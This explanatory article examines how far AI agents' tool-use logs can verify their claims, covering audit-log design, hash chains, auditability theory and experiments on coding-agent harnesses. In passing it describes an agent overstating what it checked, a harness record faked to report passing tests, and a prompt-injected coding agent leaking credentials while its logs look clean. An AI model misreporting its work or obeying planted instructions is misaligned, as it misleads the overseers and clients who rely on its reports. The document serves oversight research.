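# Tool-use logs as evidence for what AI agents claim

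## What an agent's trace contains and what it is asked to prove

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools over several steps. It might search a database, open a dozen files, send an email and then write up what it found. The software around the model usually records each run as a trace, which contains the model's messages, its tool calls and their results, in order. Stored traces make up a log. Developers read traces to find out why a run failed. Deployers, the companies that run agents in their own or their customers' systems, increasingly also keep them to show clients that they can trust the agent's answers. Dai, Yang and colleagues note in *Hearsay* (2026) that such records are becoming the main evidence of what agents do.

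How much a record can prove depends a good deal on who wrote each part of it, so this section starts with how a run works.

### A run, step by step

A language model only produces output; it does not open files or send emails. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, is blunt about this: the model "never runs anything on its own". Other software does the work. That software is the harness, and the two take turns:

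1. The harness sends the model the user's request, with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs, for instance `read_file` and `supplier-07.pdf`.
3. The harness extracts the call and runs the operation.
4. The harness sends the output back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model requests another call, or it writes its answer and the loop ends.

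OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for that company's models. One reply may contain several calls. Each call has an identifier, which the harness attaches to the result so that anyone reading the trace can match the two.

The model writes the requests and the final answer, and the tool produces the results. The harness passes messages between the model and the tool and usually records them. Most of the log's value as evidence comes from this separation, because if the model misdescribes its work in the answer, the log entry for the call stays the same.

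Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clawed and Dangerous* that a proposed action may have to pass policy or permission checks before any tool receives it. A trace that holds only the model's requests therefore does not show which of them ran. Sometimes the deployer's harness does not run the tool at all. Anthropic offers versions of web search, web fetching and code execution that run on its own servers, where one request from the deployer can set off several searches before a reply arrives. The reply lists what ran and what came back, so the deployer's log holds a copy of the provider's account of events that the deployer did not observe.

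### One entry, field by field

The following example is constructed; no agent ran it. A client asks a procurement agent which of its supplier contracts renew automatically. The agent answers: "I checked all 12 supplier contracts; three renew automatically." The log holds twelve read calls, one per contract. Ten returned the full text, one returned a truncated text because the file was longer than the tool's limit, and one returned an error. The entry for the truncated read might look like this:

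| Field | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | When the harness ran the call |
| Run and call | run-381, call-07 | Which task the call belongs to, and which request it answers |
| Identity | procurement-agent 2.1, for user m.okafor | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Tool | `read_file` | The operation |
| Inputs | `supplier-07.pdf` | What the model asked for |
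| Result | fingerprint b71e…40 | The text that came back, or a short code computed from it |
| Status | truncated, 30 of 52 pages | Whether the call succeeded, failed or stopped partway |

Published designs agree on much of this. The sample entries of Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, name the agent, the user, the tool, its arguments and the time. A trade-press checklist, TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, adds the model version, the output and whether the action succeeded. (A CISO is a company's chief information security officer.)

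Logs differ in how much content they keep, and checking an answer depends on that content. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a database call whose log entry lacks both the query and the data returned as covered but not recoverable, because a reader knows that the call took place but can reconstruct nothing about it. Smaller omissions can also mislead. If the harness in the contract example kept no status field, the truncated read would look normal, and the log would seem to show eleven contracts read in full.

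### What the agent says about its own work

A trace also contains a good deal of text the model wrote, including narration, the agent's own description of what it did. "I checked all 12 supplier contracts" is narration, whether it appears in the final answer or in a message halfway through the run, and it is still only narration when stored in a log. Dai and colleagues separate three kinds of material when they examine a record: the agent's own words, tool output the harness recorded, and material from a party outside the harness. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), which tests harnesses for safety violations, goes further and takes no evidence from agents' self-reports. It relies on recorded tool calls, resource access and messages between components, plus snapshots of the environment before and after each run.

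The model's written reasoning is harder to classify. Many models write out reasoning before they act, and log designs increasingly include a place for it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format that captures reasoning traces beside messages and tool calls, and TechTarget's checklist includes "how the model made its decision". For that item, a log can hold only the text the model produced on the way to its decision. This visible reasoning can diverge from whatever produced the actions, according to slides for a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. If the procurement agent's reasoning contained the line "contract 12 has no renewal clause", but the entry next to it showed that the read of contract 12 had failed, a reviewer should go by the entry.

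### Debugging traces and audit logs

Engineers built most agent tracing for debugging, and its defaults reflect that. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for what a trace of an AI system should contain. As of April 2026, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommended recording a tool's name and the call's identifier, and required an error type if the call failed. The call's arguments and result were opt-in, and the default was to leave out instructions, inputs and outputs because they are bulky and often sensitive. Under those defaults, the contract log would show only twelve uses of `read_file`, one with an error, and no reader could tell which contract the agent had failed to read.

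An audit log serves someone who was not there and may have reason to doubt the operator. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that an agent's own records can be useful telemetry but cannot by themselves give a third party proof that the operator is unable to disown. In their design, the user's side, the agent and the outside service each keep separate records, linked by a shared identifier. The service records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported.

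A more formal log does not always contain more information, though. The sample action record in that draft shows that an agent created a calendar event, on whose behalf and with what permission, but not which event. For privacy, the draft's preferred way to refer to tool outputs is by fingerprint, with the text stored elsewhere or left out. Such records suit questions about authority, but someone checking the claim "three renew automatically" needs the renewal clauses, which even a sound audit log may not contain.

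Even when a trace records full content, the reviewer still has to match each claim to its evidence. An ordinary trace does not connect the word "three" in a claim to three particular entries. *LEDGER* (2026), which proposes a way to arrange agent records for human review, puts this linking in a separate layer above the capture of prompts, calls and errors. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also proposes showing users the consequential steps and current state, developers the full trajectories and errors, and auditors details such as policy versions, credential scopes and overrides.

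### Hashes, hash chains and signatures

Three devices from cryptography turn up in nearly every proposal for trustworthy logs.

A hash is a short code that a fixed procedure computes from a file or text. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different one, and with a sound procedure nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash. If a log stores only a contract's hash, a reviewer can later check whether a copy of the contract matches the text the harness recorded, but has to get that copy from somewhere else.

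A hash chain extends this to a sequence of entries, each of which includes the hash of the one before it. If someone changes "truncated" to "complete" in entry 7, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 8, which reveals the edit. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the edit by recomputing every later entry, so Zhao asks for another party to hold a checkpoint, a copy of the chain's state at some moment.

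The holder of a secret key computes a digital signature from the key and the record being signed. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder signed exactly that record.

Nian and colleagues rank logs by these protections, from none, through append-only storage (where nobody can delete or reorder entries) and hash chains, to signatures. The protections all preserve integrity, meaning that the entries have not changed since someone wrote them. They don't ensure that the entries are true, because a harness can sign a false entry.

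### From a log to a trusted answer

In the contract example, five questions arise between the log and a client's reliance on the answer. Any one of them can turn out badly even if the others turn out well.

1. *Did the recorded calls happen, and did the harness record all of them?* Zhao borrows this pair from financial auditing, where occurrence means that the recorded events took place and completeness means that the record contains every event. Completeness is the harder half, since no field in a log reveals an event that nobody wrote down. Dai and colleagues found a case in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three calls in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves a record with neither the reply nor the refusal in it. Every line of that record is true.
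2. *Is the recorded result what the tool returned?* A harness could store a shortened or reformatted copy, or file the wrong output under a call.
3. *Does the claim follow from the result?* If the agent says that contract 4 renews automatically, the text it fetched has to contain a clause to that effect. This relation between a claim and a recorded source is support, and judging it means reading the contract.
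4. *Did the model use the result?* The harness can record that it delivered a text to the model. The model may still have written its answer from a guess, from its training or from another document, and a correct answer looks the same either way.
5. *Is the source itself right?* `supplier-04.pdf` may be a draft that the parties replaced two years ago. A flawless log of the agent reading the wrong contract is still flawless.

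The log contradicts the agent's claim "I checked all 12 supplier contracts" if "checked" means "read in full", because one contract came back incomplete and another did not come back at all. If "checked" means "tried to open", the claim is consistent with the log, though few clients would take it that way. Even the refutation depends on the log being complete. If the agent had successfully retried the failed read but the harness had dropped the retry, the log would look exactly the same. Under Zhao's rule, when a violation consists of something missing, the record that should hold it must be complete for the period in question.

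The log neither refutes nor confirms the claim "Three renew automatically." If the agent found all three among the ten contracts it read in full, and read those ten correctly, the true number is between three and five, because the truncated contract and the unread one could each contain a renewal clause. If the log stores the returned texts, a reviewer can check the ten. If it stores only hashes, the reviewer must first obtain the contracts. Either way, the log doesn't show whether the model relied on the clauses or whether the files were current. The log is therefore useful for exposing the overstatement in the first half of the agent's sentence, but checking most of the second half, which the client will act on, requires other evidence.

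### Basis of accountability, or too easily believed

Nian and colleagues make the strongest case for logs. They imagine an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for a human operator. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Without a trustworthy record, nobody can establish what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, or who was responsible. They therefore argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They add that logging causes little delay. In their test, checking each call before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. TechTarget extends the argument to clients, suggesting that detailed, immutable records can do much to build stakeholder trust. Legal duties to log, such as the EU AI Act's for high-risk systems, are another reason to keep records.

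The doubters worry about what readers will conclude from logs, but they do not want fewer of them. Dai and colleagues take their title from the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct, and they apply the rule to any record that only the harness wrote. In their experiments, every model that read such records overestimated how much of the evidence rested on something beyond the agent's own words. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads a planted instruction, leaks its user's credentials and destroys the project's history, while the logs show only a series of legitimate-looking calls. *When Agents Act Unwatched* concludes that no one should write "verified" without stating who or what did the verifying, on what evidence, and how separate the verifier was from the agent.

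The two camps partly agree. Zhao, a co-author of *Auditable Agents*, holds that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies the policy, the scope, the records that would settle it and who writes them. Nian and colleagues allow for a verdict of "undecidable" when a required field is missing. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of claim in mind. The case for accountability is mostly about actions. If the dispute is whether an agent sent an email, the log entry records the disputed action itself, and the mail server's own log can confirm it. But when a client relies on the sentence "three renew automatically", the entries record only the information that went into it, and the harness cannot record how the model got from that information to the sentence.

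## Which claims a set of records can settle, in theory

A firm might tell its clients that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Nobody could check that sentence as it stands, however good the firm's records are. It leaves open what counts as approval, which months it covers and whose records would decide. Zhao, who offers the most developed theory of what agent records can settle, therefore starts with the claim and comes to the log afterwards. A claim is auditable when someone has specified four things before any verdict:

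1. the policy, and which version of it
2. the actions and the period the claim covers
3. the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
4. the decision rule, which links what the records contain to a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails on all four. A firm also needs to choose its rule before seeing the log. Otherwise, it could decide that whatever the log contains counts as approval.

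The definition adapts a test that auditors apply before they accept a job. Under ISAE 3000, a standard for assurance work outside financial audits, a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Here the policy serves as the criteria and the records serve as the evidence. The distinction between occurrence and completeness comes from ISA 315, a standard on finding where a company's accounts may be wrong. Zhao borrows only this structure, not materiality, sampling or the independence of the auditor.

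In the worked example, the firm's agent reads one folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents out. Policy P-7, version 3, requires every external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant, a permission from an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. The auditable claim is that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March 2026 met this policy. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

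The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and one grant may apply to a batch of documents for one recipient. A client who sees a tick next to the original sentence could easily overestimate what the auditor checked.

### Three verdicts

Zhao's rule allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope meets a policy. The claim is supported when evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one conforms. It is contradicted when the records show that one authenticated action in scope broke the policy. In all other cases it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

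When records can't settle a claim, an operator can easily present it as having passed. *Operational Identity* (2026), which proposes an audit of whether a system follows its own declared rules for treating things as the same, guards against this by treating an indeterminate result as equivalent to no examination. Privacy, security and trade-secret limits often make results indeterminate. A deployer that withholds its logs, even for excellent reasons, has not supported its claim.

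The third value, "undecidable", predates AI agents. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, treated an organisation's log as a structure in which each basic statement is true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a privacy policy as the current log allows, then outputs a residual policy containing only the conditions that remain open. Auditors can run the algorithm again when more information arrives.

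### The March emails

Zhao takes the March claim through five states of evidence. The records are constructed for teaching, and no agent produced them.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves one outside lawyer. The auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true, because a configuration does not record what the agent sent.

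State B adds an email, tx-19, and three logs agree about it. The server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez approved a grant for this recipient and this attachment hash. The agent logged the send three seconds later, and the gateway logged the delivery one second after that, with a hash it had computed itself. This email met P-7. The claim about March stays open until the auditor has matched every other delivery in the same way.

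In state C, the email tx-23 was sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, but the agent's entry lists no grant, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant covering the email. This one email is enough to contradict the March claim. Alvarez may well have meant to send it, but the confirmation isn't the approval that P-7 requires, because the agent's own interface recorded it and there is no corresponding grant.

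In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 lacks both a grant and the identifier that would link it to other logs, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. An auditor would be wrong to report a violation, because the grant may have existed. The verdict is undecidable, and the lost log is a separate finding.

State E shows a limit of tamper-proof logs. The agent's log is signed, hash-chained and passes verification, but it lists three external emails with attachments while the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server holds no grant for this email either, but the case stays undecidable because nobody can establish who sent it.

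Zhao did not test the method but sketched a possible test in the chapter. It would involve planting known violations, deleting fields and whole records, re-signing a trimmed log, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" when that is correct.

### Why support is harder than contradiction

The verdicts follow from a small model with these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit an action but never records one it did not take.
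- An independent writer, such as a gateway that another team runs, accurately records what passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
- When an independent writer records an approval under a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
- If a record is complete, it omits none of the events it is meant to cover during the period.

A "world" is any course of events that fits these assumptions, together with the records it leaves. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

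The same-records lemma applies when two possible worlds have identical records but the claim is true in only one of them. A rule based only on the records must return the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of them, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

A proposition then shows that one exception is enough to contradict the claim. Suppose the records show an action in scope, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it. Independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing, so the action took place in every world consistent with these records. No grant covered it in any of those worlds, because the complete log would include such a grant. The claim is therefore false in all of them, and "contradicted" is safe.

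Three corollaries describe when records cannot support a claim. Each starts with a world where the claim is true and constructs a second world that has the same records but where the claim is false.

*Coverage.* No sound rule can return "supported" for the claim that an agent sent no unauthorized email if such an email could always have gone out without changing the independent records the rule reads. This is the case when the rule reads only the agent's log. Whenever the claim is true, the agent could instead have sent an unauthorized email that the audited party left out of its log. The rule would read the same records and return the same answer, but the claim would be false.

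*Authorization.* Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. If the independent records lack such an approval for some action, they could be the same even if nobody gave it. Neither an approval recorded only by the agent nor an independent record that omits the recipient is enough to show that the action was authorized.

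Signatures and hash chains can help show that log entries haven't been altered, but not that the log is complete, even if an outsider holds checkpoints of the entries. Leaving an email out of the log doesn't change the signed entries or their checkpoint, so both still verify. Zhao cites a test by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

An auditor can contradict the March claim with one well-documented email, but supporting it requires evidence about every email that could have gone out, including any that nobody recorded. The conditions in the corollaries are necessary but not sufficient. A gateway log provides coverage only if no email can bypass the gateway.

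Some of this asymmetry comes from how the claim is worded. "Every email had a grant" is a universal statement, so a single exception refutes it. One trustworthy entry is enough to support "The agent opened contract 7 at least once", but refuting it takes a complete log. In State C, the violation is a missing grant, so the auditor needs both the email and a complete log of grants to contradict the claim. If the policy had banned emails to the press, proof that the agent sent one would have been enough.

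The assumption that the audited party never invents an action seems generous, since a faulty or dishonest harness can write false entries. Dropping it would not make claims any easier to support, because it only adds cases where a favourable verdict might be wrong. It would, however, weaken the proposition, because an entry in the agent's own log could no longer establish that an email was sent. The auditor would also need the gateway's entry.

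### Tamper-evident logging before agents

Cryptographers described much of this limit in the 1990s. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) deals with a sensitive log kept on a machine that an attacker may one day capture. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the example of an electronic wallet that only occasionally connects to a bank's computer. The wallet and the bank start with a shared secret key. After each entry, the wallet puts the key through a one-way hash, keeps the result as its next key and destroys the old one. An attacker who captures the wallet gets the current key but cannot work back to earlier ones. The attacker can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements, so the bank will notice the tampering at the next contact.

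The protection covers only what the wallet wrote before an attacker captured it. After that, the attacker controls what goes into the log, and Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect those entries. They also point out that nobody would need the scheme if the machine had a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine, because it could send each entry there. Many company agents presumably have such a connection.

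Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the party keeping the log, the logger, is untrustworthy. Other machines send it events, and it returns a signed commitment to everything logged so far. Auditors challenge the logger to prove that a given event is still in the log, or that the current log agrees with an earlier commitment. A tree of hashes keeps these proofs short. For a log of 80 million events, the prototype needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that one event was present, while a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach insist that somebody has to run these checks, because a logger that knows nobody will audit an event can alter it without risk.

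Both designs protect an entry after someone has written it properly. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious machine could submit garbage. In an agent system, the harness submits the events, so neither design helps with a tool call that the harness left out or recorded incorrectly. For a client who distrusts the operator, the agent is like the captured wallet in the example from the day the operator switched it on.

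Researchers later asked more broadly what overseers need to know about agents. According to Nian and colleagues, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) classified the kinds of visibility that oversight requires and outlined possible mechanisms, but did not build a complete audit system.

### Five dimensions and their measures

Nian and colleagues derive their requirements from the verdict an auditor has to deliver. The verdict must cover the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible and how well the evidence is protected. They treat each of these as a dimension of auditability and give it two measures.

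| Dimension | Is the evidence there? | How good or costly is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record | Record fidelity: average share of the needed fields that survive, among actions that appear |
| Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record reveals | Gap burden: total steps or time in the phases it misses |
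| Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate: share of machine-checkable policies that the record can decide | Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record makes it determinable |
| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them | Attribution chain depth: average length of the recovered chain |
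| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: the scale from no protection to signatures | Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record |

Reconstructing each of the procurement agent's twelve contract reads might require four fields: the tool, the file name, the returned text and the status. A log that keeps only the tool and the status for all twelve reads would then have an action coverage rate of 12/12, or 1, and a record fidelity of 2/4, or 0.5. If the harness drops two of the entries, coverage falls to 10/12, or about 0.83, but fidelity stays at 0.5 because it is averaged only over the actions in the log.

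Missing fields also limit which policies anyone can check. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if it depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, however many events the log holds. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but deployers should take the result seriously when they choose what to log, because no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace. Similarly, signing an old log does not show whether anyone changed it before the signature.

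A run counts as auditable when seven of the ten measures meet thresholds that suit the deployment. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, don't affect this classification. Nian and colleagues offer no empirical guidance on where to set the thresholds, and they have not measured all five dimensions together on a single deployed system.

A more basic difficulty is that the action coverage rate divides by the number of relevant actions that took place, which an auditor cannot get from the log. An auditor who receives ten entries for twelve reads sees ten reads and has no reason to compute anything other than 10/10. Nian and colleagues concede that their measure similarly does not by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Developers can use these measures on a test run where they know what happened, but an outside auditor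 first needs an independent record.

### From actions to facts

The theory bears most directly on statements about how an agent behaves or how its operator controls it. Zhao works out what would settle six claims that operators commonly make:

| Claim | What would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the run's record that match the model, tool definitions and controls in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
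| "Every external action is logged." | The agent's log, matched in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | Grants that a user approved, covering each action and its details | What the approver understood; legal responsibility |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules that depend on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
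| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Checks against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege" (permissions beyond what a task needs). | A named version, results for each data source against a trivial baseline, and a rerun | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

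None of the six is about whether the agent's answer to a client is true. Suppose the procurement agent reports that contract 7 has no renewal clause. The four elements of an auditable claim apply fairly well to this answer. A definition of "renewal clause" replaces the policy. The scope is a particular version of the contract, with or without its amendments. The record is the full text, and its writer is whoever keeps the contract files. Under the decision rule, finding one renewal clause contradicts the claim, while supporting it requires checking the whole text.

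The same-records lemma also applies, unchanged, to claims about what a document contains, because its proof doesn't depend on the claim being about actions. For example, the read of contract 7 stopped after page 30 of 52. The log would be the same whether or not page 41 contains a renewal clause, so it can't settle whether the clause is there. The coverage result also applies, with pages in place of emails. The authorization result has no counterpart, because whether a document contains a clause doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

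The harder step is judging whether the evidence conforms. To check an email against P-7, software compares a recipient and a hash with those in a grant. A claim about what a contract says, such as the one about contract 7, has to be checked almost entirely by people, because someone must interpret legal prose. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to machine-checkable policies and leave those that depend on meaning as an open problem. Garg and colleagues met the same difficulty with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In their logic, a person must decide whether a message contains a given piece of information about a patient, because messages may be in natural language. They estimated that software could settle every basic condition in 17 of the 84 clauses on transmitting health information, and at least 80% of the conditions in 24 others.

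Labels don't reliably solve this problem. A sender can tag each message with the kinds of information in it so that a program can check the tags, but Garg and colleagues warn that a tag may not match the content. Similarly, if a procurement agent labeled each contract "renews" or "does not renew", a program would approve the agent's answer by comparing it with the agent's own label.

Even a full and truthful record can support a wrong answer. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, distinguishes a record's fidelity (whether it accurately describes how someone reached a decision) from the merits (whether the decision was right). A log could show accurately that the agent read all of contract 7 and concluded, mistakenly, that it does not renew. A reviewer can still use such a record to find the mistake. A tidy format is much less useful. Brandes planted one defect in each of 164 variants of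 three synthetic records. A standard format check rejected all 51 that lacked a required top-level property and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were blank. Because Brandes chose the defects, these counts are not error rates for real records, but they show that passing a format check guarantees little about a record's content.

Factual claims have one advantage over claims about actions, because anyone with access can still open contract 7, while nobody can observe 6 March again. Brandes argues that establishing fidelity requires evidence from outside the record, either an inspection of the cited items or a second record by a party the decider does not control. If the document is stable, inspecting it is also the natural way to check the answer itself. The reviewer then uses the log mainly to find which version of which file the agent fetched,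 and gets the proof from the file. For web pages and database entries that change, the reviewer also depends on the harness having kept the text.

Reopening the contract cannot settle whether the model relied on it, and by the same-records lemma the log cannot either.

### How independent the second writer is

Every favourable verdict in the March case depends on a writer that is accurate, complete and outside the audited party's control. Older designs made similar assumptions, with Schneier and Kelsey relying on a trusted machine and Crosby and Wallach on at least one incorruptible auditor. Zhao also assumes an independent writer and does not test how often real deployments have one.

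The March case sets a rather low standard for how separate the logs' sources must be. The firm's identity team exports the log of grants, and its IT department exports the gateway's log. That separation may be enough when the firm's management wants to check on the team that runs the agent. For a client of the firm, however, the audited party is the whole firm, so all three logs come from the audited party and, by the coverage result, cannot support the claim.

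People inside organisations sometimes tamper with records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi et al., in which some described colleagues changing the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. Most of those who noticed changes from accountability record-keeping thought the changes were positive, so the survey doesn't justify assuming fraud, but it is a reason not to treat another department's log as accurate by definition.

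Records can be inadequate even when their writer is honest. The authorization server in State D lost an hour of entries. The gateway in State E recorded the account accurately, but more than one sender could use that account. An approval may not have come from the account's holder if the session was stolen or if an agent can operate its user's browser and click "approve". Like the agent's log, the gateway's log can be missing emails, because it doesn't record any that bypass the gateway. Someone has to establish from the network's design that no email could bypass it.

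For an agent that reads documents, the obvious source of a second record is the service that stores them. A contract repository's access log could confirm that the agent requested twelve files and how much of each one the repository sent. That would largely settle the claim "I checked all 12 supplier contracts", if "checked" means "fetched in full". Other steps, such as a calculation inside the harness, may not reach any outside service, so they leave no second record unless the deployer arranges one. Zhao advises operators to route consequential actions through a component the agent does not control, and buyers to ask which record the agent does not write. A buyer who doubts the vendor as well as the agent should also ask whether the vendor runs the system that writes that record.

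## Experiments on whether the trace matches what happened

Dai and colleagues examined how many agent frameworks have the independent writer that Zhao's theory assumes, and how inaccurate a harness's own record is without one. They audited the source code of sixteen frameworks, ran five of them in a sandbox that kept a separate record of every run, and had models and people examine the harnesses' records. Nobody outside the team seems to have repeated the study yet, though other groups have built independent recorders.

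### Sixteen frameworks

The audit's main standard required a framework to keep an append-only log, protected by hashes or signatures, that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. None of the sixteen frameworks fully met this standard. Three partly met it because they keep a durable audit log, but a reader would have to trust the software that wrote the log.

Dai and colleagues also ranked the frameworks by record integrity. Fourteen were at the lowest level, meaning they keep no durable session record, or they rewrite or delete it in normal operation. Two, aider and deepseek-harness, were one level higher because they only append to their records. No framework reached the next level, which requires a second writer.

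Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, scored the frameworks in three separate passes, and a score counted only if it cited real lines in the code. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another company, repeated the audit and also found no framework that fully met the standard. Two people rescored 33 other items and agreed with Claude on 26, just under the 80% that Dai and colleagues had set as a minimum. None of those items concerned outside checking, so the finding that no framework fully met the standard depends on models' reading of the code.

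Dai and colleagues cite two studies with similar findings. Wei's survey of 70 harness projects found no audit trail written outside the runtime, and Liu and co-authors called the records of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "not yet externally auditable". A deployer can still add an outside log to any of these frameworks, but the audit doesn't measure how many do.

### The test runs

Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses for writing and repairing code: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. In each of fourteen tasks, the agent had to fix a fault in a software project within seven minutes. Eight tasks recreate failures from production incidents, such as a "dry run" option that writes data anyway. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software.

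Dai and colleagues did 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, two for each combination of harness and task. They did another 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on aider, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. During each run, the sandbox kept its own log of model traffic, processes and file changes, so they could compare the harness's record with it.

### What the harnesses' records got wrong

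Dai and colleagues patched aider to write a false record. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model never produced, which reported that the agent had re-run the tests and that they had all passed. Zhao cites these 28 planted falsehoods. A hash chain over aider's record verified in all 28 runs, as Zhao's proof about signed logs predicts.

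Records that nobody had tampered with also had gaps. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the model sent SWE-agent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 of the 28 runs, were missing from the saved record. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies that SWE-agent rejected and left out of its record because they contained more than one call. It rejected and left out another 14 because they included a timeout setting it doesn't accept. The other two remain unexplained.

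The size of the problem depended on the model. The same version of SWE-agent left misleading gaps or entries in 4 of 28 records with Claude and in 12 of 28 with DeepSeek, which more often sent several calls together. A deployer who checked the log's completeness with one model would therefore need to check again after switching to another.

SWE-agent refused at least 35 of the 37 missing calls, so the refused calls changed nothing. The record is more reliable as evidence of what the agent did than of what it attempted. An auditor could not use it to support a claim like "the agent never tried to open the payroll folder", because a refused attempt would leave no entry.

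Across all three sets of runs, Dai and colleagues found misleading gaps or mislabelled entries in 33 of 365 unaltered records. SWE-agent produced 31 of those and aider produced two. The other three harnesses had only minor discrepancies, such as a last message that was not saved when time ran out. This is fairly reassuring about harnesses that nobody has tampered with, but a reader who has only the records cannot tell which 33 have these problems.

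One discrepancy that they class as bookkeeping matters more for agents that read documents. Cline cut some long tool outputs to 8,000 characters before it sent them to the model, but kept the full text in its record. If a procurement agent's harness did the same, the log would contain all 52 pages of a contract while the model had received only the first few. In 6 of 28 later Cline runs, the model had instead received more of a long file than the record kept.

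*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026), which uses records of past runs to improve harnesses, describes the same two weaknesses. A harness may never carry out a command the model requested, and it may not return the command's full output to the model. The paper's system therefore also records calls between functions inside the harness. This helps developers find faults, but all the records still come from the harness.

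### What readers could tell from the records

Three models examined the records: Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each examiner had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the fault and say whether the agent had fixed it, and quote passages in support. Along with the record, the examiners received two files that the benchmark had produced, the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. Three other model graders marked the answers about the fault, and an answer counted as correct if two of them agreed. (One grader was also DeepSeek V4 Pro.)

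A program then labelled each quotation as narration or as corroborated, based on the source of the passage it came from. Tool output recorded by the harness and the two benchmark files counted as corroborated. In one mini-SWE-agent record, a tool message showed that a test file was unchanged, and in the next message the agent restated this and added that all checks had passed. A quotation from the tool message is corroborated, while one from the agent's message is narration. The examiners also labelled their own quotations, so Dai and colleagues could compare their labels with the program's.

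The figures below come from the 140 runs that Claude drove.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault, given the record and both benchmark files | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Named the fault, given only the final code | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| Quotations the examiner called corroborated | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Quotations that were corroborated | 69% | 41% | 48% |
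| Quotations from text the harness did not write | 22% | 16% | 16% |

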